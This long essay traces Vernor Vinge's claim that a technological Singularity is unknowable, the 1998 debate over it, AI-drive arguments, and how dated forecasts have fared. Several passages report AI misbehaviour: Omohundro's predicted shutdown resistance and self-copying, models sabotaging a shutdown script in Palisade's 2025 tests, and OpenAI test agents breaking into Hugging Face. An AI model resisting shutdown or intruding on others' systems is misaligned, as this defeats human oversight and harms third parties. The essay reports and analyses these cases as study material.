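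This is a good argument against extrapolation, and it doesn't require the new minds to be incomprehensible. Even fairly unintelligent programs would make extrapolation fail if there were enough of them. But the argument shows only that we would need a new model. Vinge's own comparison with general relativity suggests the same conclusion, since physicists respond to a singularity in their equations by looking for a better theory.

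The goldfish argument is the most far-reaching. If superhuman minds are to us as we are to goldfish, we lack the concepts that any better theory would use. Vinge thought the strangeness would come mainly from how such minds communicate. Minds that exchange far more than speech can carry might copy and merge parts of themselves, so a self could grow for one problem and shrink for the next. He thought our ideas of good and evil would not fit such a world, because they assume separate, unchanging minds with limited communication between them.

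Hal Finney criticized a similar analogy in one of the list messages he and his colleagues wrote. He wrote that insects probably understand nothing at all, so it means little to say that they don't understand us. He thought it more useful to ask whether an insect's built-in model of the world predicts what people do, at the model's own level of detail, and it often does. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people with nets, and lice and cockroaches thrive among us. We might likewise predict some simple things about superhuman minds without following their thoughts.

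This answers the claim that we could know nothing, but it isn't very comforting, because a model that has long worked can still fail when something new arrives. The butterfly's model came to fit the world over a very long time, as butterflies with worse models died. The dodo's model of large animals had also worked for a very long time, but it failed when sailors landed on Mauritius.

### "Unknowable" and "less understandable"

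Vinge alternated between two claims about the horizon. The stronger is that things beyond it are "completely unknowable", which would make any forecast no better than a guess. The weaker, from his 1998 summary, is that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. If only the weaker claim is true, forecasts get worse and explanations get harder, but they are still worth making.

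In his replies to the thirteen commentators, Vinge observed that people usually doubted whether anyone could build a machine with a human-level mind, but this group mostly objected to the claim of unknowability. He fell back on what he called the "mild form" of this claim, which he still found very credible, though his intuition favoured the strong version. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" for the strong version, and that for five or ten years a more level-headed view, similar to Hanson's, had seemed more and more plausible to him.

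On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human being. It would make decisions much as we do, using what an enormous number of unconscious processes supplied, but that material would be far better than ours. From outside, it would look like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge found this "fairly imaginable" rather than unknowable.

That satisfied Hanson, who wrote that it was hard to object much to the weak claim, though Vinge "for some reason still likes to use" the word "unknowable". But on 19 September Vinge came close to the strong claim again when he defended the word "singularity" against "horizon". He thought the change would very likely be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. "Horizon" sounded to him too much like earlier technological changes, which human minds had been flexible enough to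 absorb.

He also disliked the suggestion that the same people would still be there on the other side. He wrote that an early embryo becomes a child, but it would be odd to say that the embryo had merely passed a horizon. But he granted that somebody who became greater than human would see a horizon rather than a singularity. Three days earlier, Michael Lorrey had similarly argued that the limit of what we can imagine moves away as our intelligence grows, so nobody ever reaches it.

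Ten years later Vinge still favoured the strong claim. In a 2008 interview, Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he was probably more convinced than most people that we can't see past the event horizon, and he repeated the goldfish analogy. He seems to have held the strong claim as an intuition, which he traced to trying to write stories, and defended the weak claim when asked for reasons.

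He still speculated about how superhuman minds would compete, in a short 1996 essay, "Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?", that he enclosed with his 1998 replies. He introduced it, with a smiley, as one possible "flavor of unknowability". He thought people expect the worst because they picture animals that kill one another. But bacteria pass genes across a huge range of types, so what the losers had evolved is not lost, and companies absorb the skills of their failed rivals. Competition among minds that can merge and divide might be more like that.

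### What people could still know

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that calling an event predictable only means that some outcomes deserve more probability than others. Before the American election of 1996, for example, nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who followed the news could give him very good odds. The strong claim of unpredictability would therefore require us to have no grounds for thinking one possible future more likely than another. Mitchell Porter, another of the thirteen commentators, made fun of that position when the list discussion ended. He announced that he had listed the possibilities for the Singularity, flipped a coin, and confirmed that a superintelligence really would be incomprehensible.

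Nielsen thought the surest predictions concern what no mind can do. A signal that traveled faster than light would let someone send messages into the past, which physicists have good reasons to think is impossible. People also keep discovering such limits without new physics. In 1982 researchers used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

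Nielsen's example from computer science was a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. The input is a short description of a logic circuit, and the task is to work out what the circuit outputs. A description a few hundred symbols long can specify a circuit with more parts than there are atoms in the Earth, and with any method, the time needed grows exponentially as the descriptions get longer. Nielsen wrote that this had been proved for both ordinary and quantum computers, but the proof covers only ordinary computers that use no randomness. Few experts expect randomized or quantum computers to avoid the exponential growth.

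Vinge accepted this kind of argument. He had once suggested that after the Singularity any goal might be attainable if people could state it and measure success objectively, and he agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain unattainable. But Nielsen admitted that such limits may not be very interesting. They rule out a few things but leave room for almost everything people worry about. Experts already find politics and economic life hard to predict, and he wasn't sure whether anyone could say much about them after superintelligence arrives.

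Hanson rejected the analogy that superintelligences would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He denied that minds stand in a single line from stupid to clever, with each unable to understand those far above it. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between restricted systems and general ones, which can express a vast range of ideas. Goldfish don't understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding. Humans are general systems, and so, in a sense, are some very stupid computers, which can represent almost anything we explain to them in enough detail. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a mailing list message from July 1998, Hanson proposed using existing concepts to imagine a "zoo of possible minds" and work out which kinds people would build and which would prosper.

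He accepted that the best understanding of future minds might require concepts nobody had yet developed. But he saw little reason to think people couldn't develop them, or at least follow an explanation, since groups already understand and manage systems that no single person could. He thought our view of the future fades "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a wall.

Damien Sullivan made the most ambitious objection. A universal computer can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, and a person with a pencil and plenty of paper can imitate one. Sullivan concluded that a superior mind differs from ours only as a new computer differs from an old one. He compared a difference in kind to the difference between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no evidence of anything that stands above us in that way. He thought that even if everything people have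 discovered were obvious to a newly created superintelligence, a broad-minded human with enough time could probably follow its next discoveries.

The condition "with enough time" makes this claim much weaker than it sounds. Suppose a machine performs a thousand trillion steps in one second of thought. A person checking one step a second, without sleep, would need about 32 million years to finish. Even then they might not understand the thought, just as a clerk who multiplies long numbers by rote may not know what the calculation is for. A July 1998 message to the Extropians list, apparently also by Sullivan, added the condition "Unless we run out of memory." Its author thought that whatever happened would very likely be explainable to us, which is a claim about understanding events afterwards, not predicting them.

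Bostrom thought that goals and competition would be more useful than logic for predicting the future. If many independent agents compete, we should be able to use economics to predict some of what they do, however clever they are. If one superintelligence dominates, the future depends on what it values, and people can influence those values because they will build it. He imagined a small number of "tracks", one for each set of values that influential people are likely to hold when they build it. Each track leads towards the state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever the superintelligence values. We might still find it hard to work out what that state would look like, or what it would be like to live in it. He also predicted that superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

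Dan Clemmensen had already raised the obvious difficulty in July, in reply to a paper in which Hanson derived predictions mathematically from first principles. Clemmensen found the paper well reasoned but said it rested on "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how a superintelligence would be built and what it would want. The same objection applies to Bostrom's sphere.

Smart, the futurist who proposed the spiral of shrinking ages, relied on trends rather than motives. According to Chou's notes on the 2003 lecture, he said that the future as a whole isn't predictable but that "special subsets" of it are extremely predictable. He recommended checking whether a proposed trend holds for two or three years, and then for five or ten. The test is sensible, but the argument from models still applies to it, because a trend that has held for ten years has held only while people were driving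 it.

Smart nevertheless made forecasts for the period after the Singularity, which he dated to around 2060. He expected intelligence to turn inwards, towards smaller and denser computers, and eventually to end in something like a black hole. Bostrom expected it to spread outwards through the galaxy. Both were well informed, so their opposite forecasts are fairly good evidence for Vinge's weak claim.

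Most of these objections are compatible with the weak claim. Nielsen's odds and physical limits, Bostrom's tracks and Smart's trends show that some knowledge is possible, and Vinge could accept all of them. Only Hanson's distinction between general and restricted minds and Sullivan's universal computer challenge the word "qualitatively", because both imply that no mind stands above us as we stand above goldfish. They make it likely that people could in principle learn anything about a superintelligent mind. But the weak claim survives, because we might not learn it in time for it to be useful.

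### Predicting the result without the moves

In two October 2008 blog posts, "Expected Creative Surprises" and "Belief in Intelligence", Yudkowsky used chess to explain how you can predict that a strong player will win without being able to predict their moves. He later called this state of knowledge Vingean uncertainty. If you could always predict where the world champion would move, you could make those moves yourself and would play at least as well.

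The result of a chess game can be much easier to predict than its moves. Suppose a club player watches a champion and guesses the next move correctly 40% of the time. The chance of guessing forty moves in a row is 0.4⁴⁰, or about one in eight quadrillion. But if the champion is rated 400 points above the opponent, the champion can expect to score about 91% of the available points under the standard rating formula.

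Yudkowsky then replaced the champion with a random device that picks each move with exactly the probability the observer assigns to it. Suppose the observer gives a total of 5% at every turn to moves that look sound but fall into traps the observer can't see. Over forty moves, the device has an 87% chance of falling into at least one trap, so it will probably lose. The champion sees the traps, so the observer should bet on the champion and against the device, even though the observer's odds for each single move are the same in both cases. Believing that a player is intelligent means expecting that the moves that surprise you will mostly help that player.

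The observer also has to know what the champion is trying to do. In giveaway chess, the first player to lose all their pieces wins. An observer who mistook such a game for ordinary chess would expect the champion to finish with the stronger pieces, and would be more confident in this wrong prediction the better the champion was.

This corrects the novelist's argument. As a mind becomes more capable, we become less certain what it will do but more certain that it will achieve its goals. Fallenstein and Soares's Vingean principle applies this idea to a machine evaluating a smarter successor. Yudkowsky added that we can recognise intelligence without knowing its purpose. If we found a huge and obviously well-designed alien machine, we could infer that its builders were clever, and perhaps guess what some of the parts did.

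Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, defended the older view. He argued that unpredictability is inseparable from superintelligence, and that it makes no sense to want thoughts no human could think and also want to know them in advance. That is true of the thoughts, but it can still make sense to want a particular outcome. A patient can want an operation to end in one particular way while also wanting the surgeon to do things the patient would never have thought of.

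Chess is unusually favorable to prediction, though, because the rules are fixed, the goal is known, and players can't discover new kinds of moves. A superintelligence might have options that no person has considered. Those options wouldn't make it less likely to succeed, but they would make the side effects very hard to foresee. We might predict with confidence that a machine will eliminate a disease but have no idea what else it will do in the process, even though that is what we would most like to know.

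### Whether anyone could steer

Bostrom thought the strong claim did practical harm. If nobody can foresee how present actions will affect the world after the Singularity, he wrote in 1998, nobody has a reason to try to make it go well. Suppose a laboratory must choose between two designs for a superintelligence. If the future is strictly unpredictable, every outcome is as likely with one design as with the other, so the laboratory may as well take the cheaper one. Hanson complained that "unknowable" had become a mental block for many clever people, and that Vinge's admirers rebuked others for thinking about what would follow the Singularity. He asked Vinge to rebuke these admirers, and Vinge replied that, in a soft takeoff, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

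Yudkowsky's views at the time show how calling the future unpredictable could mislead. In a September 1998 message, he listed unknowability among the features of his concept of the Singularity. In his essay for the debate, he answered "Mu", the Zen reply that rejects a question, to the question of what life would be like afterwards. But when he asked whether the Singularity was a good thing, he answered "Yes" and gave his reasons.

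1. Questions about right and wrong have true answers.
2. Superintelligences are better than we are at finding true answers.
3. They are also more likely to be moved by what they find, and better able to act on it.
4. So whatever they do will probably be right, or at least better than what we would have done.

This is a very bold forecast about superhuman minds from somebody who thought them unknowable. He accepted even its most extreme implication, writing that if they exterminated you, it would be for reasons so compelling that you would help them if you had their intelligence. He also thought it a "hideously bad idea" to give an AI arbitrary goals, because the words in the goal might come to mean something else. For example, a machine told to serve humans might decide that "humans" included robots. He preferred an AI whose goals rested only on logic, and he expected such an AI to become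 inert if its reasoning failed.

He saw the risk in the first step and conceded that if morality was arbitrary he could be "suicidally wrong". The third step is weaker, because a machine might work out exactly what people mean by "right" and still have no reason to do it, just as a historian of religion may have no reason to pray. Bostrom had already explained this problem in the same debate. He saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, except that he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

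By 2001 Yudkowsky no longer relied on intelligence alone. In *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length document for the Singularity Institute, he argued that an AI would be friendly to people only if its designers deliberately made it so, but that it wouldn't become selfish or rebellious by itself, since humans got those habits from evolution. His central idea was that the AI should treat what its programmers told it about its goals as evidence of what they meant, not as a final definition. The AI could then treat a badly expressed goal as a mistake and help correct it. In 2004 he replaced the document's account of what the AI should aim for with a new target, which Cortese summarized as what humanity would desire "if we were smarter and more amenable to consensus".

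In the autumn of 2008, around the time of the chess posts, he published a series about how he had changed his mind. He recalled that his doubts began in a small way, when he asked himself what an AI should do if there was no objective morality for it to find, and decided that it needed a fallback. For some time he treated friendliness as a precaution against an unlikely case. He gave up the original argument only when he began to think of a superintelligence as an optimisation process, a system that steers the world towards a target, whatever that target is. He then saw that building the AI he had planned in the 1990s might have destroyed everything he cared about, and in his post about this, "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", he criticised his earlier self as harshly as any of his critics had.

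The two sets of posts are connected. If a powerful mind reliably reaches its target, the most important fact about the future is what that target is, and people choose it, or fail to, before the point beyond which they can't predict the future.

### Two forecasts across the horizon

Bostrom used the same reasoning in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a short 2003 conference paper. He argued that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives and would be extremely good at achieving its top goal, whatever that was. If a well-meaning team mistakenly gave it the top goal of manufacturing paperclips, it would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. He also thought we might get a false utopia, a world that looks desirable to us now but lacks something essential that we forgot to ask for.

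In the paper, Bostrom also predicted that a machine that starts with a friendly top goal would not deliberately get rid of it. Like a Gödel machine, it would judge the change by its current goal. Bostrom compared this to friendship, since someone who wants to turn himself into a person who will hurt you isn't your friend. He therefore recommended that designers make friendliness or philanthropy the top goal from the beginning.

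The main objection is that the paper assumes a mind with a top goal, and such a mind may never exist. People have no top goal, only many half-formed wishes that conflict and change. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has argued that a very intelligent system would probably be untidy and self-organising, and that such a system is unlikely to pursue anything as pointless as paperclips for long. Today's language models don't have an explicit top goal either, since nobody writes one into them and training only makes some kinds of behaviour more likely. Bostrom's argument for stability covers only deliberate changes, so a system that keeps rewriting or retraining itself might still lose its original goal by accident.

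In "The Basic AI Drives", a paper for a 2008 conference, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro tried to predict how an AI would behave without knowing its goal. He began with a seemingly harmless example, a robot that only plays chess. Without careful design, he argued, it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anybody's safety. It would not need to hate or fear anyone to do these things, because it can't win games while switched off and could win more of them with more computers.

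He called such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something counteracts them. A system with almost any goal will tend to improve itself, keep its goal unchanged, protect itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. It will also tend to avoid fooling itself about its success, as EURISKO did when one of its rules took credit for other rules' discoveries, and to make its choices consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each exchange, can keep trading the same drinks until the money runs out. A system that can redesign itself would remove such loops. Economists have shown that an agent whose choices are consistent in the right ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some quantity.

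The last step of the argument is the easiest to challenge. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximises some quantity. A robot that only twitches is perfectly consistent if the quantity is its number of twitches. We therefore can't predict from consistency alone whether a system will seek power or try to survive. To derive the drives, we must also assume that the system cares about lasting results in the outside world and makes long plans to achieve them. The claim about "almost any goal" also has exceptions. A queen helps with nearly every plan in ordinary chess but is a burden in giveaway chess.

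People can at least test Omohundro's forecast, and some have begun to. In 2025 the research group Palisade Research reported that several language models had sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down while they still had maths problems to solve. Some did so even when told to allow the shutdown. This is roughly what he predicted for the chess robot, but the models may have done it because developers train them heavily to finish tasks and work around obstacles. In Omohundro's argument, the system works out for itself that it can't finish the task if someone turns it off, and the experiments don't settle whether the models did.

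## The dates and early signs the writers gave, and how they have fared

Many writers of the period named years in their forecasts, and some of those years have now passed. Omohundro gave no date for his forecast about AI drives.

When Vinge was working on his 1993 essay, the writer Charles Platt pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. A forecast of "within thirty years" can't be proved wrong if people keep renewing it. Vinge therefore gave calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

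Yudkowsky's date was a deadline rather than a prediction. In his plan for reaching the Singularity, he set 2010 as the target for finishing a seed AI and preferred 2005, but he added that this was "not the most likely date". He feared that somebody would use molecular machines in a war that could wipe out humanity, and he wanted the AI to come first. He thought people couldn't count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020.

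Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, outlined a case for expecting superintelligence by about 2033. In a 2008 postscript he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, because one could also make a case against it, and that he gave superintelligence by that date less than a 50% chance. Moravec's firmest date in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) was for hardware. He predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), his estimate of the brain's power, before 2030.

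Kurzweil expected machines to reach the human level by 2029 and put the Singularity in 2045, by which time he thought they would have multiplied human intelligence a billionfold. He kept both dates in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He thus expected sixteen years between the two events, while Vinge thought the Singularity might follow human-level machines within weeks.

| Writer | Wording | Kind of claim | Status in October 2026 |
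|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "more probable than not", "within the twentieth century" | Forecast | Expired, and wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 and 2003 | "surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | Forecast | Right about 2005, open until the end of 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 million MIPS "in home computers before 2030" | Hardware forecast | Nearly met by graphics chips |
| Bostrom, 1998 | "within the first third of the next century" | A case, not a forecast | Open |
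| Yudkowsky, 1999 | "2010, with 2005 being preferable" | Target | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Human level by 2029, Singularity in 2045 | Forecasts | Both open |
| Smart, 2003 | "Circa 2060" | Forecast | Open |

Whether an open forecast comes true will depend partly on how the Singularity is defined. Vinge's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) described it as the arrival of creatures who "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". The AI systems of 2026 don't meet that standard, although they outdo most people at many kinds of intellectual work. Smart's test was much easier to pass. According to Chou's notes on the 2003 lecture, the Singularity of 2060 begins when AIs claim to be self-aware. Google's chatbot LaMDA made that claim in 2022 to Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the company, who believed it, though almost nobody else did.

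### What the hardware dates rested on

Most of these forecasts combine an estimate of how much computing a brain does with a guess about when that much computing will become affordable. Moravec's estimate was the most influential. He started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists knew what it does and robot vision programs did something similar.

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
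2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The last step is the least certain. By Moravec's figures the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would have given 1 million MIPS. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec explained that he had scaled by neurons in the 1980s but switched to volume because the brain's neurons tend to be much larger than the retina's. The choice moves the date by only seven to ten years, because a hundredfold difference is fewer than seven doublings and computers were doubling in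 power every 12 to 18 months.

Moravec's own dates had moved a good deal. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer as powerful as a brain in about ten years. At the end of the 1970s he thought it would take twenty, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories put in. By the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 machine with the necessary power in 2020 or 2030, and by the late 1990s a $1,000 machine by about 2030. The early dates depended on funding that never came, although the shifting dates look like the kind of promise Platt complained about. After the mid-1980s the date barely changed, even though his estimate of the brain's power rose tenfold.

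Bostrom used Moravec's figure as a lower bound. For an upper bound he counted the signals passing between neurons and got 10¹⁷ operations a second. Starting from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, he calculated that the best machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower figure by 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed the upper one in 2018, both within the ranges he gave.

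Moravec's forecast for home computers has also held up well. In 2022 Nvidia began selling the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers that cost about $1,600 and could do more than 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Moravec had in mind a machine that could run any program at full speed, and an ordinary processor is still at least a hundred times too slow. But people run neural networks on graphics chips, so it seems fair to count them.

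Moravec also had a reason to expect machine intelligence to improve as hardware did. From 1960 to 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, barely enough for an insect by his reckoning, because researchers had to use cheaper and cheaper machines. When that power began to rise after 1990, programs started to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

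By 2021 Yudkowsky was arguing that such reasoning can't produce a date. The arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power an AI needs given that knowledge. Moravec's graph showed only the first of these. Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, we couldn't use it to predict when the world would end without knowing today's minimum.

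Computer chess shows how far software improvements can reduce the computing power a task needs. Moravec calculated that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS when playing chess. That was a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level performance while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, or about 300 MIPS by Moravec's conversion. Within twelve years, better software had cut the computing power needed for very strong chess by a factor of about ten thousand.

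His figure also covers only the computation needed to run a mind, not to produce one. He expected "big computers at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside robots, to do the training and copy the results into many cheaper machines. AI companies now work in much this way, but he greatly underestimated how much computation training would take. The largest training runs now take more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take a computer with the power he attributed to the brain about 30,000 years.

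Vinge's range had a similar basis. He described a 1992 workshop where most participants agreed with Moravec's earlier estimate that computers would match the brain in 10 to 40 years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, and that the computers of the time might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, closing that gap would take about fifty years.

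### The signs Vinge told people to watch for

Vinge distrusted dates extrapolated from trends. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he advised an audience of programmers not to "buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated". He recommended working out several scenarios and watching for the symptoms of each, as he had been doing since 1993.

Vinge found a change in how people make software the most informative symptom. In 1998 he wrote that if programming remained a deterministic kind of engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint, his suggestion that software gains very little from better hardware. If programmers turned to biological methods, the Singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years it might be best to describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. By 2005 he was speaking of programming as evolution, embryology or teaching. He expected the resulting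 software to waste far more computing power than programmers of the day did, and he thought nobody would be able to say exactly where the waste was.

This was an excellent forecast, and its timing was good. In 2012, a neural network trained on over a million labelled photographs, AlexNet, won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, fourteen years after Vinge wrote. Training has since produced the most capable systems. But the methods are only loosely biological. Bostrom also expected progress to come from networks that learn, but he thought backpropagation, the usual way of training them, worked only up to a few thousand neurons, and he looked to brain research for something better. Engineers instead got backpropagation to work in networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable weights.

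Failures of large software projects are a much weaker sign, since Vinge expected some whether or not a Singularity was coming. There have been many. In 2011 the British government dismantled a national programme for health records after spending billions of pounds, and in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. But AI models are also enormous software projects, and they have improved greatly as the hardware did. In his April 2005 talk Vinge also listed "more and more software bloat with less and less payoff", and there is some evidence of this. In September 2026 MIT Sloan described research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

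In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected hardware performance curves to flatten if people failed to automate the design of better hardware. One did flatten around 2005, when the clock speeds of ordinary processors almost stopped rising after decades of rapid growth. Chip makers responded by putting more processors side by side, which suits neural networks very well, and the price of computation continued to fall. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* added weak demand for hardware to the symptoms of failure. Demand has instead been strong. *Fortune* reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $96.2 billion, more than double that of a year earlier.

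The evidence on jobs is mixed. Vinge predicted that automation would take over higher and higher-level work until only a small elite did anything truly productive. In 1998 he specified that the sign would be persistent unemployment, "not just job slots moving to new sectors". Automation has reached high-level work, including programming and parts of mathematics, but persistent unemployment has not generally followed. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement of workers, but they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This could be the start of what Vinge described, since employers who want fewer people usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. But the gap could also close as young people choose other careers, in which case the jobs would only have moved.

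Machines are also learning human skills in a different order than Moravec expected. He compared computing power to a flood rising over a landscape. Arithmetic was already under water, chess and theorem proving were the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the mountain tops. Conversation has turned out to be much easier for machines than he thought, and language models can discuss nearly anything while robots still have trouble with housework.

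Vinge also wrote that one sign of the approaching Singularity would be that the most effective research organisations no longer suffered crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers more than $100 million each. A company would hardly pay so much if its machines could do the same work, so by this sign the Singularity was not yet close.

In Vinge's story, the researcher who protests that he was "just tweaking some parameters" speaks when it is already too late, so his remark can't serve as an early warning. Developers have had smaller surprises, though. In July 2026, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI realised four days later that its own agents had probably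 carried it out. OpenAI was surprised by what the agents had done but already knew they were capable, so the incident only partly resembles the arrival of a mind that nobody expected.

### How a world without a Singularity would look

In his 2007 talk, Vinge described in more detail a future in which he had been wrong about the Singularity. The software failures from his 2003 notes are so bad that owners have to abandon their projects. Buyers then lose interest in faster chips, and manufacturers slow down even though physics would allow further progress. Research on new materials stagnates, partly because it depends on better computers. Data storage keeps improving longest because its structure is simple and regular. People end up with wonderful entertainment and huge databases that they can't use properly, and they call the period the "Age of Failed Dreams". In 2040, elderly nerds in retirement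 homes ask where the Singularity is.

He saw some consolation in this. Steve Edelson had suggested to him that the number of important insights people fail to have grows exponentially, because nobody can keep up with what others have found. If progress slowed, people might catch up, and perhaps rewrite a century of bad software.

Vinge then looked tens of thousands of years ahead. Nuclear powers might return to their old standoff and destroy civilisation. A peaceful fall in population might bring a golden age in which everyone was rich and people lived long enough to care about the distant future. Or civilisation might repeatedly collapse and recover, which he found much more plausible than the golden age. Humanity has only one history to learn from, so he recommended cheaper access to space and self-sufficient settlements there, which could try different ways of living and compare the results.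 He still considered the Singularity the most likely outcome, barring catastrophe.

Some software now gets better when it runs on more hardware, so the world of 2026 doesn't resemble Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams. But the later part of his story could still happen for commercial reasons. According to *Tom's Hardware*, four American technology companies planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in AI. Yet McKinsey found in August that the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profits had stayed at 37%. If customers don't earn enough from AI to pay for the chips, demand will fall and manufacturers will slow down, even though the software works.

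### The comparison with religion

Critics have often explained the dates by comparing the Singularity to religious prophecy, since both involve an approaching last day, a greater intelligence and the promise of eternal life. Several people in the 1998 debate had already made the comparison.

David Brin, a science-fiction writer and physicist, saw Vinge's idea as the latest of many hopes of rising above the human condition. People had once placed such hopes in prayer, and later in Marxism, psychoanalysis, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. He noticed that these hopes often come with contempt for ordinary society, which tends to be unkind to nerds. Broderick wondered whether the Singularity was a cargo cult, and regretted that its date fell so close to those that superstitious people had chosen for the end of the world. Sandberg and More both saw a resemblance to religion. Sandberg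 worried that the idea fitted too well into the place religion holds in our minds, and that it made people feel helpless.

Vinge suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs", and he thought any thinker who denied such a bias was deceiving himself. This made him wary when Yudkowsky called the Singularity both good and inevitable, because people who believe that about an event stop looking for reasons to prevent it and stop asking whether it will happen. Vinge added that such a pair of claims is sometimes true. Someone who said in 1945 that antibiotics would spread around the world and do a great deal of good would have been right.

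In the blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that Kurzweil promised in his book to "achieve the dreams of the ancient religions", and that he took hundreds of supplements a day to live long enough to see this happen. But Aaronson considered him a humane idealist rather than a fanatic.

None of this shows whether the forecasts are true. We should be suspicious of a date that somebody gives without reasons and hopes is right. If the person gives reasons, as Moravec did, we can check them whatever the person hopes. The real danger is treating a hope as evidence. Brin thought a singularity was highly likely, partly because weapons of mass destruction were spreading and he found the alternative too awful to accept. That is a good reason to hope for greater wisdom, but it doesn't make greater wisdom more likely.

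### Do forecasters choose dates they will live to see?

One version of the charge can be tested. In the 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that colleagues who hoped to move their minds into machines expected this to become possible just before they were likely to die. The journalist Joel Garreau made a similar observation, and in 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law.

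Some of the writers in the table fit the law suspiciously well. Good would be 84 at the end of the twentieth century, Vinge 86 at the end of 2030, and Moravec and Kurzweil both about 81 in 2029. Good lived to see his forecast fail. Vinge died in 2024, six years before the end of his range. But a few cases prove little, because anyone in middle age who expects something to take thirty or forty years will seem to fit the law. Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who were much younger, chose dates when they would be about 30 and 60 respectively.

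Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) tested the law on a much larger sample in *How We're Predicting AI*. They used 257 statements about the future of AI that Yudkowsky's institute had collected, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these to a single year and compared the wait it implied with the forecaster's remaining life expectancy. If the law were true, many of the dates would fall shortly before the forecaster's expected death. They found no such pattern, but more than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI in about 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they were writing.

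That may be a more damaging result, because a date twenty years away is close enough to interest people and distant enough that nobody will soon prove the forecaster wrong. The sample isn't representative, however, because people who expect AI in five hundred years rarely announce it. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later discovered that another well-known finding of the study, that experts' dates looked like everyone else's, came from a misread spreadsheet column. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, but the mistake doesn't affect their test of the Maes–Garreau law.

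### The dates people give now

The latest surveys differ by decades, partly because they ask about different things. In late July 2026, about 1,800 people on the forecasting site Metaculus put the arrival of a "weakly general" AI in August 2028, and about 1,900 put the first general AI system, which has to pass much harder tests, in October 2032.

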